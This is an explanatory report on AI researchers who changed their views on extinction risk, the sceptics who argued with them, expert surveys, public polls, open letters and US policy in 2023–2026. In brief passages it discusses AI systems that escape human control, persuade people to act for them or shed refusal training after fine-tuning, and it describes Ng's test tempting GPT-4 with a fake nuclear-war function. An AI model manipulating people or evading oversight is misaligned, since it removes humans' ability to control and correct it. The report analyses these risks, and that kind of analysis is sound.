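The physicist John Hopfield invented an early kind of neural network that stores memories, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. He signed the pause letter. When he won the prize, he said that modern AI unnerved him as a physicist because he did not understand it well enough to know its limits. He does not seem to have said anything earlier that contradicts this worry, so he may have changed his mind, or he may not have been asked before.

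Ilya Sutskever turned to AI safety work in 2023, but there is little sign that his beliefs changed. He was Hinton's student, helped win the 2012 image contest, and co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement, and that July he became joint head of a new OpenAI team for controlling superintelligent systems. But in the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, he had already compared the likely relationship between advanced AI and people to the one between people and animals. We don't hate animals, he said, but we don't ask their permission before building a highway. In November 2025, when he was running a company called Safe Superintelligence, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI able to learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

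Samuel Bowman, who also signed the extinction statement, had become worried before ChatGPT existed. In October 2021 he argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers were so keen to deflate hype that they were understating what their systems could do. A year later he was urging his colleagues to take AI safety seriously. He may well have been less worried in 2018, when he was designing tests for language models, but that is a guess based on his research topics.

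Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, another signatory, wrote a paper in 2019 about AI systems that would design better AI, and discussed in it whether building them would be safe. Like Bengio at about the same time, he was already worried about the technology he was pursuing.

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, colleagues of Hinton's at Toronto, signed the statement. Grosse was already also working at Anthropic, and Duvenaud joined the company later. Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people might lose influence over their own societies without any machine rebelling. Both men were at least thinking about such questions before ChatGPT, since the acknowledgements of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) list them among that summer's participants. Individual answers are anonymous, so there is no dated earlier view to compare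 with the later one.

None of the six passes the test. It probably misses some real converts, because hardly anyone asks mid-career professors about human extinction before the topic is in the news. Hinton's change is traceable largely because journalists had been interviewing him for years.

### LeCun on text, sight and goals

According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. The same survey found that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That might explain why some people are calm, but it can't explain why LeCun is, because he had argued about instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell in 2019 and understood the idea.

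LeCun had also decided before ChatGPT came out that language models were not the way to human-level AI. In June 2022, his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed machines that would learn how the physical world works, largely by watching it, and use that knowledge to plan. Bengio also thought in 2022 that language models lacked something important, but unlike LeCun, he was astonished by how well they did without it. LeCun told reporters in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative".

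LeCun's best-known reason is a comparison between a language model's training data and what a small child has seen. He gave the sums in early 2024. A word fragment takes up about two bytes (a byte is eight bits), and he assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. So:

language model: 10^13 fragments × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

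child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^7 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

On these figures the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model, although a person would need well over 100,000 years to read the model's training text. LeCun concluded that no machine will reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone. In later talks he cut his estimate of the data carried by the optic nerves to a tenth, and training sets had grown by then, so the two totals were roughly equal. His conclusion did not depend on the factor of 50, because he could still say that a child takes in as much data through four years of sight as there is in nearly all the text on the public internet.

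But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, as with Hinton's comparison between speech and copied weights. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes on LeCun's first estimate and learns almost nothing. LeCun answers that repetition helps, because a learner can only discover patterns in data that have some. That's partly true, but children who are blind from birth receive none of these data and still learn to talk and reason. Touch and movement must supply a good deal of what they need, though these senses carry much less data.

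The argument also applies only to models trained on text. If these models lack visual data, companies can train them on video, which is close to what LeCun wants to do. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily a long one.

He had a second argument, about the way language models write. Suppose that each new word fragment has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n fragments is correct is then:

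P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each fragment has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 fragments is right 37% of the time, and one of 500 fragments less than 1% of the time. LeCun thought this flaw was built into the method. The formula is correct if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer. But if a model can correct a mistake in the next sentence, a long answer can be as reliable as a short one. GPT-4 could already write working programs several hundred fragments long, so either its error rate was far below 1% or many of its errors were harmless.

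On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun made a specific prediction that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everybody knows this, but he believed that no text explains it. By the end of the year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun had chosen the example himself to show what text could not teach, and he was more confident about it than the evidence allowed, though he could reply that ChatGPT gives the right answer without understanding tables, and that any single example was bound to be fragile.

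LeCun relies on design to make human-level AI safe when it does arrive. In the system he proposed in 2022, the machine would predict the results of each action it might take, score those results against objectives its designers had fixed, and choose the action with the best score. These objectives would include safety rules. For example, the designers of a kitchen robot could give a very bad score to any movement that brings a knife near a person. A cleverly worded prompt can get a chatbot to behave in ways it was trained to avoid, but LeCun thinks this machine could not act against its objectives, because it would have no other way of choosing what to do.

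LeCun's proposal might be safer than fine-tuning a language model. But the rule about the knife works only if the machine recognises people and correctly predicts where the knife will go. It learns to do both from data, so the designers can't write these abilities in. The objectives also have to cover every kind of harm that matters, which was Russell's point about the coffee robot. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix such problems as the machines improve. In June 2023 he compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Jet engines did become extremely safe, but people learned how to make them safe partly from crashes, which kill a few hundred people at most.

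The safety of LeCun's alternative design will not help if companies reach human-level AI with descendants of GPT-4 instead.

His position has since changed little. In January 2025 he said at Davos that the current kind of language model would be out of date within three to five years. Critics sometimes attributed his lack of alarm to his job, since Meta had a commercial interest in fewer rules. But he kept the same views after leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, though that company's success also depends on his being right about language models.

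### Ng, Schmidhuber, Cho and Mitchell

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to millions online, said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI about as much as about overpopulation on Mars. After the extinction statement, he said he could not see how AI would cause extinction and asked to talk to people who could. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an article in his newsletter, granted that there was little doubt AI posed hazards and said the real argument was about which were the most pressing.

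He talked to Hinton, among others, and in June 2023 the two published a short account of what they agreed on. They said that AI scientists should reach some consensus about the risks, as climate scientists had done, and that settling technical questions first would help. One such question was whether AI models understand the world, and both thought that they do.

Hinton spent much of the spring of 2023 arguing that language models understand what they say. Andrew Ng agreed but was still not afraid, so that question can't have been what divided them. By October, Ng was telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because it would bring rules that hurt their smaller competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's theory.

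Ng also ran an experiment, which few people on either side had done. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause most of those emissions. He tried several versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign.

The result counts against a crude picture of AI, in which a machine told to save the climate takes the instruction literally and kills everyone. GPT-4 had evidently learned that this is not what people mean. The result is weaker evidence about the dangers that worried Bengio, because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests, and a short round of fine-tuning could undo that training. GPT-4 was also not intelligent enough to get away with anything harmful. Ng has not changed his view much since. In 2025 he told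 an audience at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, that human-level AI was overhyped and that for a long time people would be able to do many things that AI couldn't.

Jürgen Schmidhuber remained a sceptic, although he agrees with the converts that AI will surpass human intelligence. He co-invented the LSTM, a network that was the standard tool for language before the designs behind GPT, and he has said since his youth that he wants to build a machine cleverer than himself, so his timeline did not shorten much in 2023. That May he told the Guardian that nobody could stop the development of AI, that nearly all of it was meant to make people's lives longer and easier, and that people should not fear it. He also expects superintelligent machines to take little interest in humans.

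Sutskever's remark about animals and highways shows the problem with that. Ants as a group have survived our lack of interest in them, but we kill the ones on our building sites. Schmidhuber has often pointed out that most of the resources machines could use are in space, which makes a conflict on Earth less likely. But machines would start with the resources on Earth, because they would have to get to space first.

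Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, a former postdoctoral researcher under Bengio, didn't sign the extinction statement. In 2014 he, Bengio and Dzmitry Bahdanau had introduced attention, a method that lets a network pick out the relevant words in a passage, and every GPT model depends on it. In a June 2023 interview with VentureBeat, Cho complained that talk of extinction was crowding out more useful discussion and that the public treated a few famous scientists as heroes. He thought neither science nor safety advances through a few heroes. His warning about deferring to celebrities is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Hinton and Bengio are right.

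Aidan Gomez was blunter. As a 20-year-old intern at Google, he had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in GPT. Fortune quoted him in May 2023 as saying that the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. He thought it was unproductive to imagine a model getting hold of nuclear weapons. But Hinton had said at a conference that same day that such a system would not have to act directly, because it could persuade people to act for it. Gomez ran an AI company, Cohere, so he had a financial interest in people staying calm about AI. Hinton shared that interest to some extent, because he had invested in Cohere.

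Melanie Mitchell, who took the sceptical side in a public debate with Bengio in Toronto that June, had the most thorough scientific objection. She argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. A person who passes a bar exam, for example, can probably do many other things, because people need broader abilities to pass, but a machine may pass without those abilities.

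She has also tested the point with puzzles that go back to her work with Hofstadter. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave such puzzles to people and to GPT models, first with the ordinary alphabet and then with a scrambled one. People did nearly as well with the scrambled alphabet, but the models did noticeably worse, which suggests that they relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary one. Hofstadter was struck in 2023 by how much such models could do. Mitchell, his former student, looked at much the same technology that year, using ideas they had developed together, and was struck by how easily it failed.

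Mitchell's results are good evidence that GPT-4 did not reason as people do, but they don't show when a later model will. She objects to the confidence of the researchers who changed their minds, and has never claimed that human-level AI is impossible.

### Did other researchers move too?

The people in this report are all unusual, so it helps to compare them with ordinary researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has several times surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences, asking much the same questions each time. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a demanding version of human-level AI. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast puts the chance of reaching that level at 50%, and the median estimate of the chance that AI causes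 human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| When researchers answered | How many | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years closer, to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six. Hinton and Bengio also shortened their estimates, though their range of 5 to 20 years ends before 2047. But the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe did not change. Most researchers seem to have reacted to ChatGPT as if timing and danger were separate questions.

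The shift in dates is real, but it may not reflect a deep change in view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the shift was too large to be chance, and that researchers from the four publications added in 2023 answered much like the rest. But the survey also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. It's odd for researchers to expect machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner when they expect the individual tasks only one year sooner.

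Wording also made a big difference. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance gave an average answer of 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for the probability for particular years implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked when all occupations could be automated, which sounds almost the same as all tasks, the date was 2116.

AI Impacts did not publish the results of its December 2024 survey until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and that people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3% from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential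 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small number of them switch from 5% to 10%.

Neither median describes a typical opinion well. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions. Mitchell pointed out in April 2023 that only 162 had answered the one about control, though campaigners were quoting the result as the view of AI researchers in general.

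Portfolio reports that even in the 2024 survey, more researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern (83%) than thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Researchers also split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Their views on pace may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

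## Did the converts change public debate about AI?

Public worry about AI rose sharply in 2023, and newspapers began to treat human extinction as a serious subject. Hinton and Bengio contributed to this, but no study seems to have isolated their effect. Their warnings came within weeks of GPT-4's release, while company chiefs and established campaign groups were giving similar warnings. The two men probably did more to make the warnings credible than to spread them. Other researchers became more willing to talk about catastrophe that year, though their estimates of its likelihood hardly changed.

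### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute had existed since 2014, so it did not need a convert to start the pause letter. The institute and its co-signatories wanted a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

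The signatories gave a mixture of reasons. They asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two are about catastrophe, so someone worried only about propaganda and unemployment could sign without fearing catastrophe.

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch. The story named Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first, and listed Bengio after a co-founder of Pinterest and a co-founder of a cryptocurrency company. Bengio's signature probably did more to make the letter respectable to other researchers than to get it into the news.

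The letter had a mixed reception from the start. On the day Bengio signed it, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a reply calling it misleading and its dangers "sci-fi". No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

### What the signatories meant

Signing the letter did not necessarily mean believing that AI might destroy humanity. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The Institute had approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication, and these early names had helped to make the letter famous.

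Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

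They signed the letter mainly because they wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

When Struckman and Kupiec asked what troubled them about AI, many talked about existing or near-term problems: false information, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and a few companies growing too powerful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about badly paid workers who screen disturbing content for technology companies. Among the exceptions was James Koppel, who builds tools for programmers and thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

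The study began as a course paper and has not been peer reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people the students emailed contributed, and people with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who fully agreed with the letter. Still, the interviewees approved how the paper presents their views, and their answers make it hard to treat the letter as a petition about extinction. Bengio was more worried than most of them about losing control of AI, but nearly all of them would have agreed with his stated reason for signing, that AI was accelerating unexpectedly.

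### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety avoided this ambiguity two months later by asking people to sign a single sentence of 22 words. Vardi could sign the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, but signing the new statement meant agreeing with its only line. However, it committed its signatories to very little, and a company chief could sign it and still train a bigger model. DW pointed out that the signatories did not explain what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

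Hinton and Bengio were the first two names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, as did professors from China, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Barto had also signed the pause letter. He told Struckman he worried about badly specified objectives, a concern much like Stuart Russell's.

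The Center's staff wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Suppose ten researchers in a department each privately think the subject deserves discussion but assume the other nine would laugh. Nobody mentions it, and the silence seems to confirm their assumption. A public list of names can end the silence without changing anyone's beliefs about AI.

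The converts may have changed public debate somewhat. Over a third of the language researchers in the 2022 survey that Bowman cites already thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Yet Bengio told Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that only about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question. In autumn 2023, he thought it might be 5%. These figures are guesses, and he laughed as he gave them. They also measure something different from the survey, since researchers can agree that a catastrophe is plausible without paying attention to the risk.

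The AI Impacts surveys support the same conclusion. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe did not rise between 2022 and October 2023. It should have risen if Hinton and Bengio had persuaded many colleagues that the danger was greater than they had thought.

### Whose warning made the news

The New York Times began its report on the statement by attributing the warning to "a group of industry leaders", and named the three company chiefs before Hinton and Bengio. DW's headline also attributed it to "top AI executives". Journalists apparently found it most striking that people who sold AI were saying it might kill everyone.

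But readers had reason to distrust the executives. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors, as Andrew Ng later complained. Hinton had just given up his job at Google and Bengio was a professor, so their signatures made the statement harder to dismiss as marketing.

Hinton's departure from Google was also a news story that only he could provide. Its effect on coverage is hard to isolate because GPT-4, the pause letter, Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate and the extinction statement all came within about eleven weeks that spring. A weekly count of articles about extinction might show a jump just after 1 May, but one could not tell from it whether the same articles would have appeared a few weeks later anyway.

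*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the growth of concern: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and people began to worry about where faster development might lead. This must be much of the explanation, but it partly overlaps with the one that credits the converts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had helped to change the converts' minds too, so some of ChatGPT's effect on the public probably came through the famous scientists it had alarmed.

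### What the polls show

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people several times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| When Pew asked | American adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
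| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 points in under eight months, after barely moving the year before. The samples were too large for chance to explain the rise. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when most people had not tried it. The spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, both letters and Hinton's resignation all came between that survey and the next, so the timing of the rise fits any of them.

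Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so someone who fears for her job, or whose father lost money to a voice-cloning scam, would give the same answer as someone alarmed by Bengio's essay on rogue AI.

YouGov polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, five days after Bengio signed the pause letter and four weeks before the news about Hinton. It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In mid-May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, a figure the Center for AI Safety quoted in its press release.

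The 15-point gap between the two polls is not good evidence that Hinton changed public opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions. It is easier to agree that something threatens humanity's future than to be concerned that it will end the human race. When YouGov repeated its question in June 2025, 43% were concerned. So many Americans were already uneasy before Hinton resigned, and two more years of warnings from him and others did not noticeably add to their number.

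The unease also didn't turn into much action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public pressure on governments. It suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. That is also a reason to take the result seriously, because campaigners who wanted to frighten people with extinction would have preferred the opposite result.

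### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell before a live audience in Toronto. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The Canadian organisation Munk Debates hosted the event.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. An unusually large share, 92%, said they might change their minds. Bengio described his change of mind, and he and Tegmark argued that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. LeCun argued, as usual, that people would not build unsafe machines, while Mitchell called the fears speculation that diverted attention from real problems.

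The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the result as a swing of 3 points against the motion, which means that 64% still agreed with it. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the side that gains votes wins a Munk debate.

A news item from Munk Debates (2023) describes the three-point swing as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions. But the swing is a net figure, and it would also have been 3 points if 13% had gone from yes to no and 10% from no to yes. It is also unclear how many people answered the email, and a swing this small could easily result from differences between those who replied and those who didn't.

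At most, the result suggests that a convert's own story does not persuade an audience when another Turing Award winner is there to disagree with him. Most people who read about Hinton in May 2023 did not have LeCun there to rebut him. The audience had also paid to attend a debate about AI, and two-thirds already agreed with Bengio, so he could lose more supporters than he could gain.

### The charge of skipping present harms

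Some of the harshest criticism of Hinton came from people who had been warning about language models before him. Margaret Mitchell (no relation to Melanie Mitchell) had led an AI ethics team at Google with Timnit Gebru. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models that she had written with Emily Bender, Mitchell and others. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

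Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he had power at Google, especially when Gebru lost her job. She thought it was a privilege to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women in order to worry about "something farther off".

Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors had made a similar case against the pause letter a few days after its release. They argued that the danger came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's writing and pictures as training data. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose what they train their systems on and answer for the results. The dispute was awkward for the Future of Life Institute because the first work cited in the letter's notes is the critics' own paper, *Stochastic Parrots*, which had warned readers not to see intelligence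 in fluent text.

Meredith Whittaker also criticised Hinton's timing. She had helped organise a staff walkout at Google in 2018 and now ran the foundation behind Signal, a private messaging app. She told Fast Company in May 2023 that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. She thought people should fear the power of the companies that control AI, and that stories about machines with minds of their own made this danger harder to see.

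When CNN asked Hinton that week about the researchers who had raised concerns at Google before him, he said their concerns were not as existentially serious as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He later told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that he still thought being replaced by a superior intelligence was the greater threat. At a conference in Toronto in late June, he listed six dangers, including discrimination, unemployment, military robots, false news and the threat to human existence.

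The complaint about Hinton's silence is fair, since he could have defended Gebru in 2020 without believing anything about superintelligence, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the danger. It applies less to Bengio, who had been warning about biased data and other present harms for years. Gebru and Mitchell had studied language models before most people had heard of them, yet the press paid far less attention when they lost their jobs than when Hinton, already famous and 75, left his voluntarily.

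The critics' other claim, that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, is older than the conversions. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere. By 2023 the editors of Nature were also urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* argues in reply that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to be worth investigating.

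Bengio told Lovely that the choice between preventing present harms and preventing catastrophe was false. He pointed out that a register of large models, or an agency that monitors them, would help against disinformation and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. This is true of the measures he chose, but others help with only one problem. Banning discriminatory hiring software, for example, does nothing to keep a superhuman system under control. Someone who can't get a loan because of a small, old model isn't helped by a limit on the size of new ones.

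### Testing the distraction claim

Researchers can partly test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance to guard against picking out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them.

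Participants who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms such as bias and false information did not change. If the critics were right about individual readers, that concern should have fallen. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

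That is strong evidence against one version of the claim. People can worry about two things at once, and reading a headline about extinction doesn't make them worry less about other things. But the experiment measured what people felt after reading a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of reading them for a year. Hoes and Gilardi also compared different messages without varying who delivered them, so their result can't show whether a warning from Hinton worries people more than the same warning from a campaign group.

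Mitchell and Gebru were at least as concerned about institutions. A member of the public can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a legislative committee that spends a day on rogue AI has one day fewer for hiring software. Newspapers have limited space, and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in a review of the dispute, and concludes that the survey result does not show what happens to regulators' attention or to funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

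Settling that would require knowing what legislators and funders would have done with their time and money if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have spent them on addressing discrimination by AI, or they might have ignored AI altogether. Fear of extinction may have brought politicians to the subject, and some may have stayed to work on the smaller problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that talk of future AI could distract people if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms. The pause letter doesn't fit this description, since its first two questions were about propaganda and jobs. The extinction statement comes closer because its single sentence mentions no present harms, though the Center said in its press release that dealing with those was crucial too.

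### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 (September, according to its own list of letters), the Future of Life Institute released a much more ambitious statement. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of a six-month pause. Governments would lift it only when there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Hinton and Bengio both signed, the first time both had signed a demand that companies stop something. In 2023 Hinton had thought it naive to expect even a short pause.

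The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. It would have required them to give up something they were trying to build. But the Institute lists 134,015 signatories, more than four times the 31,810 it lists for the pause letter. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Prince Harry, so the idea had spread far beyond computer science. The numbers are a poor measure of how public opinion changed, because anybody could sign and famous signatories attract more signatures. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter of their own.

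## Did the converts change what governments did?

The clearest case is in Britain, where ministers asked Bengio in November 2023 to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. He was still leading it in 2026. In the United States, he asked for licences and bans, but President Biden's executive order mostly introduced reporting rules, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. California's governor vetoed the bill that Hinton and Bengio campaigned for and signed a weaker one the following year. By December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was quoting both men in support of a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had not passed one.

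A government's decision is hard to trace to one person's warning, because politicians seldom say who persuaded them and often hear the same advice from several people. Comparing what a convert asked for with what the government then did helps, as does checking whether someone else asked for it first.

### Washington in 2023

Within days of leaving Google, Hinton said the White House had asked him for advice (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, 4 May). That week, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. KSL's account of the meeting, *White House ends rally with Google, Microsoft, ChatGPT creators*, mentions Hinton's warning, but the officials' agenda covered risks, safeguards and responsible innovation in general terms. Any advice Hinton gave the White House was private, so outsiders can't link it to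 anything officials did later.

Bengio testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, and his advice is in the Senate's records. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the other witnesses as Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

In his written testimony, Bengio named four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, how far its goals differ from what people intend, how intelligent it is, and what it can do in the world. He treated each as something governments could act on. A government can therefore reduce the danger before anyone knows how to give a machine the right goals, for example by limiting who may use a system or keeping it off the internet.

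He wanted governments to scrutinise AI more closely than they do medicines, transport or nuclear power, and to impose criminal penalties for developing systems with dangerous capabilities. He also wanted a network of secure laboratories in several countries to prepare defences against rogue AI. He suggested tying email and social media accounts to people who had registered in person with an ID, so that machines could not easily take over large numbers of accounts.

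Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. It overlaps with Bengio's list as follows:

| What Bengio asked for in July | What the order did in October |
|---|---|
| Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computation | Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Documented safety analysis and independent audits | Companies had to share the results of their own safety tests on those models |
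| Labels on AI-generated content | The Commerce Department had to write guidance on labelling |
| Controls on making dangerous organisms | Federally funded researchers had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders |
| Licences for the most capable systems | Nothing |
| A ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe | Nothing |
| A worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the one for nuclear energy | Talks with other countries, but no treaty |

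The threshold of 10^26 operations was several times higher than outside estimates of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so the reporting rule probably covered no model that existed when Biden signed it.

Roughly half of Bengio's list appears in the order in some form, but others were asking for the same things. His registration proposal cited an essay that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published on 12 July. Four days before he testified, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. Biden also had his own reasons to worry. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found plenty more to worry about. Bengio's testimony probably made these ideas more respectable, but there is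 little sign that the order would have been different without it.

A licensing system would have required legislation, which some senators supported. Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II* quotes Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, as saying he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". In September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a framework with licences and an independent oversight body. This was the closest the Senate came to what Bengio had asked for. But Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May, so the framework can't be credited to Bengio alone.

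Nothing came of Bengio's earlier attempt, and on 6 December 2023 he tried again at a private forum on "doomsday scenarios" organised by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. In his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he reminded senators that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. The following May, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan in which they asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and left most of the rules to committees.

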